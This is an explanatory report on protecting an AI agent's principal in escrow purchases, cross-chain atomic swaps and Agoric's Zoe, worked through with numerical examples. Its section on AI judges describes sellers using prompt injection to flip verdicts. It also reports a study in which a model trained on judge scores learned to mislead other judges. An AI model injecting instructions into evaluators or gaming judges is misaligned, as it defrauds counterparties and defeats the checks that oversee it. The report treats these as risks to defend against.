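Let γ be the probability that the arbiter rules for the wrong side. A dishonest seller who contests expects to gain xγ − λ(1 − γ), which must be negative to deter it. An honest seller who contests a false complaint expects x(1 − γ) − λγ, which must be positive. Together these conditions give

xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ,

and some λ satisfies both only if γ is below one half. With a price of $300 and an arbiter that errs in one case out of five, the wager must be between $75 and $1,200.

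Setting the wager equal to the $300 price gives the strongest incentive to be honest, but it also increases the most the firm can lose. A dishonest seller who contests loses $180 on average with a $300 wager, compared with only $20 with a $100 wager. Such a seller still wins one time in five, and the firm then loses both the price and its wager. That loss is $400 with a $100 wager and $600 with a $300 wager, which exceeds the firm's $500 stake.

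### Deposits from both sides

Some designs drop the arbiter and rely on deposits that both sides lose if the deal fails. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes one for physical goods. For a $300 item, the buyer and the seller each put in $600. Once the buyer confirms receipt, the buyer gets $300 back and the seller gets $900.

If the seller sends nothing, the firm can refuse to confirm delivery and leave its $600 locked, or confirm falsely and lose only $300. A buyer who cares only about money would confirm, and a dishonest seller can work that out in advance. The paper proves that the contract's logic is correct if both sides follow the procedure to the end, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

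*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) offers a better solution for digital goods, in which the contract checks complaints. The buyer must already know the file's hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file shares. The seller sends an encrypted and signed copy. If the buyer complains, the contract decrypts that copy and compares its hash with the one agreed. If the hashes differ, the seller loses its deposit and the buyer gets back its payment and deposit. Otherwise, the buyer loses its deposit and still pays.

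Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that two self-interested parties will both act honestly. But if the seller sends a string that nobody can decrypt, the contract cannot determine who is at fault, so it destroys both deposits and the payment. An honest firm that deposited $300 would lose $600. If the buyer never responds, everything stays locked. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis does not cover someone who accepts a loss to hurt the other side, and they suggest that larger deposits may help. But larger deposits also raise the most that a firm with a fixed stake can lose.

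Here E, the set of permitted counterparty behaviour defined earlier, includes only sellers' actions that serve their own financial interest. This is a much stronger assumption than that the blockchain works, and a single compromised or badly programmed selling agent would violate it.

### When a program can judge delivery

For some digital goods, the parties can agree on an exact test and no one has to exercise judgement. Maxwell proposed the best-known method in 2011, and in 2016 a buyer used it to purchase the solution to a Sudoku puzzle with bitcoin. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Gomez-Martinez and colleagues describe the steps:

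1. The seller encrypts the solution with a secret key and sends the buyer the encrypted solution and the key's hash.
2. The seller also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file contains a correct solution and that the key with that hash will open it.
3. The buyer checks the proof, then locks the payment in a smart contract.
4. The seller collects the payment by publishing the key on the blockchain before a deadline.
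5. The buyer reads the key and decrypts the solution. If the seller publishes nothing in time, the buyer can reclaim the payment.

The seller cannot take the money without revealing the key, so the buyer's loss from a failed deal is limited to fees and a delay. The same kind of lock can protect swaps of tokens between two blockchains. Ciliberto and colleagues apply a related idea to services. Their travel contract pays the agency when it receives a machine-checked proof that the agency has met the goal, and otherwise refunds the family at the deadline.

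The guarantee depends on the proof system. The practical proof systems used in Maxwell's method need public parameters, and anyone who knows the secret behind them may be able to forge proofs. Letting the buyer or the seller create the parameters is therefore dangerous, and later researchers showed that the original protocol was insecure. Gomez-Martinez and colleagues avoid these parameters for some goods, such as a digital signature, but not necessarily for a Sudoku solution. FairSwap instead uses a smart contract to carry out the exchange, and its successor OptiSwap runs the costly part only if the parties disagree.

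The guarantee also covers only what the test measures. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a text on some subject and tests for a list of keywords. A seller who sees the test can string the keywords together into nonsense. Likewise, a program can check that the firm's dataset has 10,000 valid image files, each with a permitted label, but a dataset with randomly assigned labels would pass.

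Sampling can help a buyer judge whether a delivery is good. For a dataset of labeled pictures, the seller first commits to the file by publishing its hash, and only then are 20 pictures drawn at random for a person to inspect. If a third of the labels are wrong, the chance that all 20 look right is (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%. If only 2% are wrong, all 20 will look right about two-thirds of the time. A sample of this size will therefore almost always expose a badly labeled dataset, but will often miss a few errors. Sampling is also little use for goods whose quality is a matter of opinion, such as a logo or a marketing plan.

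### How much to deposit, and when to check

Inspection costs money, so it may not pay to check every deal. *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2019) works out how often to check and how much the parties must deposit. It assumes a check always shows correctly whether the seller sent the file.

In their first contract, the buyer never reports anything. In the version considered here, the buyer makes the whole deposit, and the seller receives it only if the contract checks and the seller proves delivery. Let m be the least the seller would accept for the file, c the cost of proving delivery, and α the probability of a check. Sending the file is worthwhile for the seller only if its expected payment, less its expected cost of proof, is at least m. The deposit D must therefore satisfy α(D − c) ≥ m, so the smallest workable deposit is

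D = m/α + c.

Rare checks save money on verification but require large deposits, which have a cost because the money could be doing something else. If that cost is a fraction δ of the deposit, the cheapest probability of checking is

α = √( δm / ((1 − δ)c) ), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose the seller wants at least $300, a check costs $60 and tying up money costs 1%:

| Probability of a check | Deposit | Expected cost of checks and idle money |
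|---|---|---|
| 22% (the cheapest) | $1,395 | $27.30 |
| 68% | $500 | $45.50 |
| 100% | $360 | $63.00 |

The cheapest contract is poorly suited to a firm with a $500 stake because it pays the seller nothing in 78% of deals and $1,395 in the rest. Those payments average out to a fair price only over many purchases. Keeping the deposit within $500 costs about $18 more per deal. The seller could supply part of the deposit instead, but in return it would want to be paid in some unchecked deals.

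Checking costs much less if the buyer reports whether the file arrived, because the contract then needs to check only after a complaint. If both sides expect that, the seller delivers and no check takes place. The deposits need to cover only the larger of m and c, so here the firm deposits just the $300 price.

However, some versions of this contract destroy the money after certain complaints, which deters false complaints but can leave a cheated buyer without a refund. When a check costs less than the file, the contract can avoid destroying money only by checking every complaint. The version that checks every complaint is clearly the right choice for the firm.

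### The $300 dataset in escrow

Suppose the firm uses Schwartzbach's contract, pays a $5 fee that nobody refunds, and has to add a wager if it disputes the delivery. Its loss depends on the wager and on what goes wrong:

| What happens | Loss with a $100 wager | Loss with a $300 wager |
|---|---|---|
| The seller sends nothing and does not contest the dispute | $5 | $5 |
| The seller sends nothing, contests and wrongly wins | $405 | $605 |
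| The file is worthless, but the judge accepts it | $405 | $605 |
| The file is good, the firm rejects it and the judge rules for the seller | $105 | $305 |
| The arbiter is silent and the deadline refunds everyone | $5 | $5 |
| The arbiter is silent and the deadline pays the seller but returns the wagers | $305 | $305 |
| The arbiter is silent and there is no deadline | $405 locked or spent | $605 locked or spent |

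The figures for the rejected good file are calculated as if the firm keeps the file and it is worth $300. If the judge wrongly sided with the firm in that case, the firm would get the dataset for only the $5 fee and the seller would bear the loss. So sellers have good reason to insist on wagers or on a default that pays them.

If the firm accepts a worthless file without a dispute, it loses $305. Disputing risks another $100 for a chance to recover $300, which makes sense if the judge is likely to rule correctly. The firm must set aside the $100 before the agent starts. After the price, the fee and the $100 wager, a $500 stake leaves $95 for computing time. If the agent spends more than that, it cannot afford to dispute the delivery.

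### AI models as judges

Human judgement is slow and expensive for a $300 purchase. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an e-commerce platform where 17 volunteers vote on each dispute, and recruiting them typically takes several days. The accuracy of human judgement is also not well established. Schwartzbach discusses Kleros, a service that rewards jurors for voting with the majority, and notes that nobody had measured its error rate.

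AI judges are an obvious substitute. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that smart contracts for complex tasks will probably need them, because ordinary contract code cannot assess what a result means. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes paying the seller unless the buyer posts a bond and objects. Panels of human experts or AI agents would settle disputes that software cannot. In Hua and colleagues' Agentic Risk Standard, an evaluator checks evidence before the service fee leaves escrow.

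Virtuals Protocol, a platform described in *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), already uses evaluator agents to decide whether a deliverable meets the terms, and the escrow pays accordingly. ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives every job a client, a provider and an evaluator. *SoK* warns that the evaluator itself becomes a target.

AI judges can be very accurate when the criteria are explicit. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested one on financial spreadsheets using 109 criteria, each with one correct example and one containing a deliberate error. The judge missed the error in 3.4% of verdicts and wrongly failed a correct example in 0.3%. With a 3.4% error rate, Schwartzbach's formula requires a wager of only about $11 on the dataset.

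Results are much worse when the judge has to work out from a conversation whether an agent did the right thing. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service cases for an airline and a shop. An AI judge almost always gave the same verdict when it reviewed the same transcript twice, but it agreed only 56.2% of the time with a scoring system that compared the final database with the correct result.

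In 11 of the cases that people reviewed, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The judge passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger model passed six. When Im gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct cases. A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. But the rule was given the task's requirements, which an escrow contract would include only if the parties had written them down. For the dataset, the judge should at least open the file and examine the labels instead of relying on the seller's delivery message.

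Real disputes are harder to score because the right answer is often unclear. Sun and colleagues collected 6,000 disputes, averaging 14 images each, and treated the human jury's majority vote as correct. Their system, in which AI jurors discuss each case and consult earlier verdicts, was 9.5% more accurate than the language models they compared it with. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers but won only 37.4% of cases, so an agent probably gains little by submitting a large volume of evidence.

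Those tests did not involve a seller trying to deceive the judge. An AI judge has to read what the seller submits, so it is exposed to prompt injection just as a shopping agent is. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best attack changed the verdict in up to roughly three-quarters of attempts. The models tested included a small one, so stronger judges may well resist better. But *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that researchers also inflated scores from a commercial judging service with active defences.

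Deception may not require a dishonest seller. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a model trained to earn high marks from an AI judge learned to write text that misled other judges too. A selling agent trained on whether escrow pays out could also learn to mislead judges without anyone intending it.

This undermines the case for wagers. Schwartzbach's contract works only if the judge is right more often than wrong, and that has to hold for the error rate a determined seller can produce, not just the benchmark average. If a seller can fool the judge in 70% of disputes, then failing to deliver a $300 order and wagering $300 on the dispute gains the seller $120 on average. An attack that works once may also work in every other deal that uses the same model. The firm can reduce this risk by having ordinary code do every check it can, and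 by letting a human review an AI verdict before the money moves. But the review has to finish before the escrow deadline, and its cost may be hard to justify on a $300 purchase.

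## Atomic swaps between mutually distrusting parties

When two parties trade tokens, they don't need a third party to judge whether each side delivered, because public ledgers show whether each transfer took place. But the tokens may be on different blockchains, and a smart contract on one blockchain cannot read data on another. An atomic swap lets the parties trade such tokens without handing both to a middleman.

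Suppose the dataset seller accepts only florins, a token on a blockchain where the firm has no money. The firm has 300 guilders on another blockchain and finds a stranger who will trade 300 florins for them. Each token trades at about $1, though the prices move. We will call the firm Alice and the stranger Bob, the usual names in the literature.

### The hashed timelock contract

Each side puts its tokens into a hashed timelock contract, which names a recipient and contains a hash h and a deadline. If the recipient submits a secret number s before the deadline and its hash is h, the contract pays the recipient the tokens. Nobody can feasibly compute s from h. After the deadline, the owner can take back any unclaimed tokens.

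Tier Nolan proposed swaps of this kind on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. Even and Yacobi proved that two strangers need a third party, and the blockchain serves as that party.

The timetable depends on Δ, a period long enough for one party to change a blockchain and for the other to notice. Xue and Herlihy (2021), in *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions*, suggest about 12 hours, to be safe. With deadlines counted from the start, the swap goes as follows:

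1. Alice invents s, computes h and locks her 300 guilders under h, with a deadline of 3Δ (36 hours).
2. Bob checks Alice's contract. Within Δ, he locks his 300 florins under the same h, with a deadline of 2Δ (24 hours).
3. Alice checks Bob's contract and submits s to it. She receives the florins, and s is now public on the florin blockchain.
4. Bob copies s into Alice's contract and receives the guilders.

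If both sides are prompt, the whole swap takes far less than 36 hours. If one of them stops, the result depends on when:

| Who stops | Alice ends up with | Bob ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, before locking his florins | Her guilders, after 36 hours | His florins, which he never locked |
| Alice, before submitting the secret | Her guilders, after 36 hours | His florins, after the 24-hour deadline |
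| Bob, after Alice submits the secret | The florins and, after 36 hours, her guilders too | Nothing |

The gap between the deadlines protects Bob. If both contracts expired after 24 hours, Alice could submit s in the last minute and collect the florins. Bob would have no time to use s himself, and Alice would then take back her guilders. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021) explains that Alice must also lock her tokens first because she knows the secret. If Bob went first, she could take his florins without locking anything.

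### Herlihy's theorem

Swaps can involve more than two parties. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) gives an example in which Carol wants to sell her Cadillac for bitcoins, but Alice, the buyer, has only a lesser-known coin. Bob will trade bitcoins for that coin, so Alice pays Bob, Bob pays Carol, and Carol transfers the car's title to Alice on a blockchain that records titles. One secret unlocks all three contracts, whose deadlines are 6Δ, 5Δ and 4Δ. If Δ is 12 hours, Alice's coins could stay locked for three days.

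Herlihy represents a swap as a graph in which each point is a party and each arrow is a transfer. He sorts the possible outcomes for a party into five classes:

- **Deal:** every transfer to and from the party happens.
- **No deal:** none of them happens.
- **Discount:** the party receives everything it was promised, but at least one of its own transfers does not happen.
- **Free ride:** the party receives something and gives up nothing.
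- **Underwater:** the party gives something up without receiving everything it was promised.

Only the underwater outcome is unacceptable. Herlihy proves that no party following the protocol ends up underwater, even if all the others collude.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Bob follows the protocol but loses his bitcoins without receiving Alice's coins. Carol must have submitted s to take the bitcoins, so Bob can read s on the Bitcoin ledger. Alice's contract must already exist, because Bob locks nothing until he has seen it. Its deadline is at least Δ later than the deadline on Bob's contract, so he has time to submit s and collect Alice's coins, which contradicts the assumption. Alice is safe because nobody can take her coins until she reveals s, and she keeps s secret until the contract that will give her the car is in place.

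Some larger swaps need several parties to create secrets. Fixed deadlines don't work for these swaps, because they can't be staggered all the way round a loop. Herlihy instead has each party sign a secret before passing it on, and each signature extends the time limit by Δ.

Herlihy proves a second theorem, about incentives, for protocols that complete the swap when everyone follows them and never leave a conforming party underwater. No group can gain by departing from such a protocol if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every party can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

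If the graph is not strongly connected, some group sends assets to the remaining parties and gets nothing back from them. That group would do better to trade internally and skip those transfers.

Now suppose the graph is strongly connected and a group gains by withholding a transfer from an outsider. The outsider follows the protocol, so it cannot end up underwater and pays nobody. The next party along the arrows then receives less than it was promised and pays nobody either. The arrows eventually lead back to the group, so the group also misses a transfer. It can still come out ahead only by receiving something and paying nothing. But any outsider that paid the group must have received everything it was promised, and tracing those payments backwards leads to one that the group made, which contradicts the group having paid nothing.

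The incentive result depends on the parties' preferences. *Cross-chain Swaps with Preferences* (Chan, Chrobak and Lesani, 2022) gives the example of a trader who owns items worth $10 and $12 to her and agrees to swap both for items worth $11 and $14. The full swap gains her $3, but giving up only the $10 item for the $14 one would gain her $4. Herlihy classifies that better outcome as underwater. Chan and colleagues show that with preferences like these, a group may have a reason to deviate from the protocol, but that conforming parties remain safe, which matters more to a principal trying to limit its loss.

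### The sore loser attack

A party can follow the protocol, avoid ending up underwater and still lose money. Once Alice has locked her guilders, Bob has up to 12 hours to decide whether to continue, which in effect gives him a free option to trade. If the guilder falls against the florin in that time, he can abandon the swap, and Alice can't use or sell her guilders until the 36 hours are up. If the guilder rises, he can complete the swap at the old price.

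After Bob locks his florins, Alice has the same choice until the 24-hour deadline. Xue and Herlihy call quitting at the other side's expense a sore loser attack. They note that volatile prices also give each side a reason to move as slowly as the deadlines allow.

Suppose the guilder falls by 20% while Alice's tokens are locked. She gets all 300 back, so the exchange guarantee has held, but they are now worth $240. She might have lost some of that $60 anyway, but she could not sell during the swap.

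A fair price for this risk is probably a few dollars. *Grief-free Atomic Swaps* (Nadahalli, Khabbazian and Wattenhofer) ignores price changes and charges simple interest on the locked money. At 10% a year, locking $300 for 36 hours costs about 12 cents. Engel and colleagues treat the arrangement as an option and consider a fee of 2% often appropriate. That would be $6, so most of the harm comes from the free option rather than the wait.

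Herlihy warns that an attacker could also do this repeatedly, proposing attractive swaps and then abandoning them. An agent that accepted each one could have its working money tied up for days without losing any tokens.

### Paying the side that waits

In ordinary finance, the holder of an option pays for it. In Xue and Herlihy's hedged swap, each side deposits a small premium before locking its main tokens. Suppose Bob should receive compensation of p_a = 1 if Alice quits, and Alice should receive p_b = 2 if Bob quits.

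Bob deposits p_b = 2, but Alice must deposit p_a + p_b = 3 rather than p_a = 1, because neither contract can detect who quit. If Alice never submits the secret, Bob cannot claim her guilders. The contract on the guilder blockchain records only that he failed to claim them, so it pays his premium of 2 to Alice, even though she caused the failure. Her 3 go to Bob, which leaves him with the net 1 he was due.

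Alice deposits her premium by Δ and Bob deposits his by 2Δ. Alice then locks her guilders by 3Δ and Bob locks his florins by 4Δ. Alice must submit the secret by 5Δ, and Bob must use it by 6Δ. In every case below, the main tokens return to their owners:

| Who quits | Alice's premium of 3 | Bob's premium of 2 | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, before depositing his premium | Returns to Alice | Never deposited | None |
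| Alice, before locking her guilders | Returns to Alice | Returns to Bob | None |
| Bob, after Alice locks her guilders | Returns to Alice | Goes to Alice | Alice gains 2 |
| Alice, after Bob locks his florins | Goes to Bob | Goes to Alice | Bob gains 1 |

Nobody compensates a party whose premium alone was locked up. Xue and Herlihy argue that this risk cannot disappear entirely, because someone has to make the first deposit and the other side can always quit at that point. But it can become very small, because the parties can protect large premiums with smaller ones. If each premium is 1/P of the amount it protects, and the two sides of the swap are worth A and B, then r rounds of premiums reduce the larger of the first deposits to

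(rA + B)/P^r.

With 1% premiums and $1 million on each side, three rounds reduce the deposit to $4. For the $300 swap, the deposit is $6 with one round and 9 cents with two, so the second round would hardly be worth its transaction fees.

Nadahalli and colleagues argue that this risk can be avoided. In their protocol, if Bob disappears, Alice can use her secret to withdraw her first deposit immediately instead of waiting for a deadline. Otherwise, the two create a joint transaction that locks Alice's main tokens together with Bob's premium, so his premium is never locked alone. This removes the uncompensated wait but not the transaction fees.

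Xue and Herlihy's hedged swap can last 72 hours instead of 36 and needs six transactions instead of four. It also increases what a party can lose through its own failure. If Bob's software crashes after Alice submits the secret, he loses his premium as well as his florins.

### Brokers and auctions

A swap requires each party to own what it gives up, but a broker does not yet own what it is selling. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) describes a ticket broker, Alice, who knows that Bob will sell two theatre tickets for 100 coins and that Carol will pay 101. Alice wants to buy the tickets with Carol's money and keep one coin. She cannot lock the tickets or the coins at the start because she has neither.

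Their solution, the cross-chain deal, adds tentative transfers. Bob locks the tickets and Carol locks the coins. The contracts then record who will own each asset if the deal succeeds and who will own it if the deal fails. Bob tentatively transfers the tickets to Alice, who tentatively transfers them to Carol, and the coins move the other way. Everyone checks what they would receive and votes. If all vote in favour, the transfers become final. Otherwise, the assets return to their original owners.

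Herlihy and colleagues require three properties of such a deal:

- **Safety:** every party that follows the protocol ends with an outcome it considers acceptable. Receiving and giving everything agreed is always acceptable, and so is no transfer at all.
- **Weak liveness:** no asset of a conforming party stays locked forever.
- **Strong liveness:** if everyone follows the protocol and accepts the terms, every transfer happens.

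Herlihy and colleagues give two ways to run the vote. One uses deadlines, much like a swap: a vote with n signatures counts only if it arrives within nΔ of the start of voting. The other records all votes in order on a single shared ledger, and each party takes proof of the result to the contracts that hold its assets. The shared ledger keeps the parties safe however late messages arrive, but the protocol can complete only if the network delivers messages promptly for a while. Everyone must also use that one ledger, and the paper sketches a proof that any protocol that tolerates unlimited delays needs something like it.

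An auction is also more than a swap, because nobody knows at the start who will buy. In Xue and Herlihy's version, the seller creates a secret for each bidder and publishes the winner's secret. The contract that holds the bids pays the seller only if she published the highest bidder's secret and no other. Otherwise, it refunds every bid. A dishonest seller can still give the tickets to the wrong bidder, but she can't collect money for them. She also deposits a premium for each bidder, which the bidders receive if the contract has to refund them.

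Deals of this kind could suit a principal with a small stake, because a brokering agent needs no money for the assets themselves. It could arrange a $10,000 sale with a $500 stake. In the hedged version, however, the broker has to deposit premiums, which can grow quickly in deals with many parties. Xue and Herlihy show that in a multi-party swap where everyone trades with everyone else, the premium of a party that creates a secret grows exponentially with the number of parties. Extra rounds of smaller premiums make that growth linear.

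None of these protocols corrects a mistake that everyone approves. In an example from Herlihy and colleagues, Carol transfers 1,001 coins instead of 101, all three parties vote in favour, and Alice keeps a commission of 901. An agent that misplaces a decimal point could lose its principal's money in the same way.

### Late messages and bribed block producers

The deadlines protect a party only if its transactions reach the ledger within Δ. An attacker can try to prevent that by flooding a blockchain with transactions or knocking the other party offline. Herlihy and colleagues describe a version of the ticket deal in which Bob collects the coins while an attack keeps Alice and Carol offline. The deadline for the tickets passes, and Bob ends up with both the tickets and the coins. The theorem still technically holds, because Alice and Carol broke the protocol by missing a deadline.

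A longer Δ makes such attacks more expensive, but it also lengthens every lock-up and gives a sore loser more time. Another precaution is a watchtower, a service that monitors contracts and acts for users who are offline.

Bribery gets around a long Δ. Block producers, known as miners on Bitcoin, choose which transactions enter the ledger. Singh and Mandal (2025), in *4-Swap*, describe how either side of a swap could pay them to ignore the other:

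- Alice submits the secret to claim the florins, and Bob bribes the producers to leave her transaction out until the deadline. He can read the secret in her pending transaction, so he takes the guilders and then recovers his florins.
- Alice claims the florins normally, then bribes producers on the guilder blockchain to delay Bob's claim until she can take her guilders back.

Awathare (2025), in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack*, calculates what the attack earns. Let v be the value of the locked tokens, k the number of blocks between the victim's claim and the deadline, b the bribe for each block and f the attacker's own fees. The attacker gains

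v − (k + 1)b − f.

The bribe b must exceed the fee that the victim offered. Suppose Alice claims her florins 12 hours before the deadline and offers a $1 fee. If the blockchain adds a block every ten minutes, as Bitcoin does, k is 72. At $1.10 a block, Bob pays about $80 in bribes and comes out about $220 ahead, before his own fees. If Alice waits until an hour before the deadline, k is only 6, and he pays less than $8. Claiming early helps, but Alice makes the attack unprofitable by offering a higher fee. If she claims 12 hours ahead and offers more than about $4.11, the bribes cost more than the florins are worth.

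Researchers have also tried redesigning the contract. MAD-HTLC makes the payer add collateral and lets block producers seize both the payment and the collateral if he tries to cheat. But *He-HTLC*, by Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues, found that this gives producers a reason to bribe the payer. He helps them seize everything, and they pay him slightly more than his collateral was worth. The paper cites an estimate that in 2021 miners with 99.9% of Ethereum's computing power were earning extra money from private transaction services, which suggests that producers would look for such profits.

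Their own design, He-HTLC, lets a producer seize only the collateral and destroys the payment. It also makes the payer reveal a secret several blocks before he can collect a refund, so to cheat he would have to bribe every producer in between. Awathare found another attack, in which one producer bribes others to hide the recipient's claim and then seizes an honest payer's collateral. His proposal, DEMBA, takes collateral from both sides and does not let producers seize it.

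The evidence for these attacks comes from game theory and test implementations, so it shows which attacks would be profitable but not how often they happen. For a principal, the larger problem is that MAD-HTLC and He-HTLC deter bribery without compensating its victim. If a spiteful or badly programmed payer bribes the producers anyway, the payment owed to the victim goes to a producer or to nobody. As with the two-sided deposits in escrow, the protection depends on the counterparty caring about its own money.

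Singh and Mandal compare their protocol, 4-Swap, with four others, including Rapidash, a 2022 design that builds on similar ideas to He-HTLC. None of the five handles every problem:

| Protocol | Protects against walking away | Resists bribes paid to producers | Resists bribes paid by producers | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan's original swap | No | No | No | 4 |
| Xue and Herlihy's hedged swap | Yes, except for premiums | No | No | 6 |
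| Nadahalli and colleagues' swap | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Rapidash | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| 4-Swap | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

### Broken cryptography and value off the ledger

A swap needs a hash that nobody can reverse and signatures that nobody can forge. If Bob could compute s from h, he could take Alice's guilders without locking his florins. Someone who could forge signatures could empty wallets directly, without attacking the swap.

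These assumptions are less secure than they seemed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any algorithm. It says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

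Signatures are probably in more danger than hashes. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built from ordinary hash functions, so a serious weakness in those functions would have affected it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda interpreted official US guidance issued shortly before the statement as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use such curves for their signatures. This is an inference, but a principal that relies on swaps should take it seriously. Replacing a blockchain's cryptography is harder than replacing a company's, because no single operator can order the change.

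If signatures fail, the firm still can't lose more than the wallet's balance, but nothing else ensures that it receives anything in exchange, so a thief could take the money and give nothing in return.

Herlihy's incentive theorem also requires every transfer of value to appear on a ledger. In his example, Carol learns Alice's secret and sends a drone to deliver the Cadillac to Alice's driveway, with no record on any blockchain. More realistically, a party could accept a secret payment to sabotage a swap. The theorem that no conforming party ends up underwater does not depend on incentives, but it covers only what the ledgers record, which in the Cadillac example is the title token, not the car.

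### Why fixed code should run the swap

These guarantees protect only a party that follows the protocol, so an AI agent that deviates from it by mistake can lose everything in the swap.

Suppose Bob messages the firm's agent before locking his florins and asks for the secret "to confirm the trade". If the agent sends it, Bob can take the 300 guilders without giving up his florins. Or suppose the agent turns to another task and submits the secret just before the deadline. Its transaction may reach the ledger too late, after Bob has read the secret.

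Neither step requires judgement, so ordinary code should carry them out, with the secret stored where the agent cannot read it. That code should:

- check the hash, amount, recipient and deadline in the other side's contract before going further;
- submit the secret only to that contract, as soon as the contract is on the ledger and well before its deadline;
- offer a fee high enough to make bribery unprofitable;
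- watch the other blockchain without interruption if it has to copy a secret from there;
- collect any refund as soon as the deadline passes.

The last item matters because in some versions, such as the Bitcoin contracts that Nadahalli and colleagues describe, the recipient can still use the secret after the deadline, until the owner collects the refund. If Bob is slow to recover his florins, Alice can wait for her own deadline, take back her guilders and then claim the florins too.

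Code with so few steps can also be verified thoroughly, which isn't possible for everything a language model might do. Xue and Herlihy checked their two-party hedged swap, and some three-party ones, with a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of actions.

The firm can reduce the danger further by taking Alice's role rather than Bob's. If its software crashes before submitting the secret, the firm gets its guilders back, less any premium. After a successful claim, it has nothing left to do. Bob's software has to keep working until the end, because he loses all his florins if it crashes after Alice's claim. The drawback of Alice's role is that she has to lock her tokens first and for longer.

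The agent can still choose the trading partner, the token and the price, and a bad choice can lose as much money as a missed deadline. If it agrees to trade 300 guilders for 300 units of a worthless token, the completed swap counts as a deal in Herlihy's classification, but the firm has lost $300. To prevent that, the code also needs a list of permitted tokens and a minimum exchange rate, and whoever supplies the current rate becomes part of the trusted base.

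## Offer safety: a refund or what was asked for

A hashed timelock contract is simple enough for one person to check completely. A contract that runs an auction or an exchange has far more code and usually holds everyone's assets while it runs. It protects users from each other, but they can lose everything they deposited if the contract has a bug or its author is dishonest.

*Offer Safety* (Sills 2019) cites an automated scan of nearly a million Ethereum contracts. The scan found quite a few that could lock up assets forever, send them to strangers or delete themselves. It also detected the Parity bug, which had already locked up $100 million worth of Ethereum's currency.

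Sills was writing for Agoric, a company that develops a blockchain platform of the same name. Agoric's solution is a program called Zoe, which holds the assets while the contract only determines who should get them. Zoe guarantees offer safety, meaning that users get either at least what they asked for or a full refund, even if the contract is faulty or malicious.

### How Zoe handles a purchase

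Zoe can only hold assets that exist as tokens. Suppose the dataset seller issues a licence token that entitles its holder to download and use the dataset. The firm will pay up to $300 in stablecoins, and the seller will accept $280. Agoric's *Zoe* (2022) describes a swap of this kind:

1. The seller starts a copy of a swap contract and makes an offer to give the licence in return for at least $280. Zoe takes custody of the licence.
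2. The contract creates an invitation for a buyer, which the seller sends to the firm. The firm's software checks that the invitation comes from the contract code it expects.
3. The firm offers $300 for the licence, and Zoe takes custody of the money.
4. The contract compares the two offers and asks Zoe to reallocate the assets.
5. Zoe checks the proposed reallocation and updates its records if it passes.
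6. The contract closes both offers, and Zoe pays each side.

The contract receives only information about the assets, according to Agoric's *Zoe Overview*. It never has the tokens themselves, so it cannot send them anywhere without Zoe's approval.

### The test that every reallocation must pass

Each offer states what the user gives, g, and what it wants, w. Let p be what Zoe would pay the user if the offer closed immediately after the proposed change. The reallocation is safe for that user if

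p ≥ w or p ≥ g,

where "≥" means at least as much of every kind of token. Agoric's *Zoe Contract Facet (ZCF)* (2022) adds two further conditions. The total amount of each token must stay the same, and every offer involved must still be open. If any condition fails, none of the proposed changes takes effect.

Here is how the test applies to three ways the contract might divide the licence and the firm's $300:

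| Firm would get | Seller would get | Zoe's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The licence and $20 | $280 | Accepts, because both sides get what they wanted |
| Nothing | $300 and the licence | Rejects, because the firm gets neither the licence nor a refund |
| The licence and $300 | $280 | Rejects, because it would pay out $580 from a deposit of $300 |

In the last case both offers pass the safety test, and only the check on totals stops the contract from paying out money that doesn't exist.

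A partial delivery with a partial refund fails the test. If the firm offers $300 for ten batches of pictures, a contract cannot give it five batches and $150 back, because that is neither the full order nor a full refund. A firm that would accept part of the order has to split it into several offers.

Agoric argues that checking each change is enough. When a user first deposits its assets, p equals g, so the test holds. Zoe accepts a change only if the test still holds for everyone whose holdings change, and everyone else's holdings stay the same. The test therefore holds after any number of changes, and the user is protected whenever the offer closes.

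An offer also limits spending, because the contract cannot take more than the user put in. If the firm offers $300, it can lose at most $300 on that offer, plus the blockchain's fees.

### Getting the money out

A right to a refund is worth little if the refund never arrives. Zoe is therefore also meant to provide payout liveness, which means that once an offer closes, Zoe pays it out promptly whatever the contract does next. Agoric explained in January 2020 that the contract can close an offer at any time, and that the system closes all open offers if it has to terminate the contract, for example because of an endless loop. The user can also close its own offer, subject to the exit rule it chose when making it:

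- **On demand:** the user can leave at any time. The request goes directly to Zoe, so the contract cannot block it.
- **After a deadline:** the assets stay committed until the deadline, when the offer closes automatically.
- **Waived:** the user cannot leave and has to wait for the contract to act.

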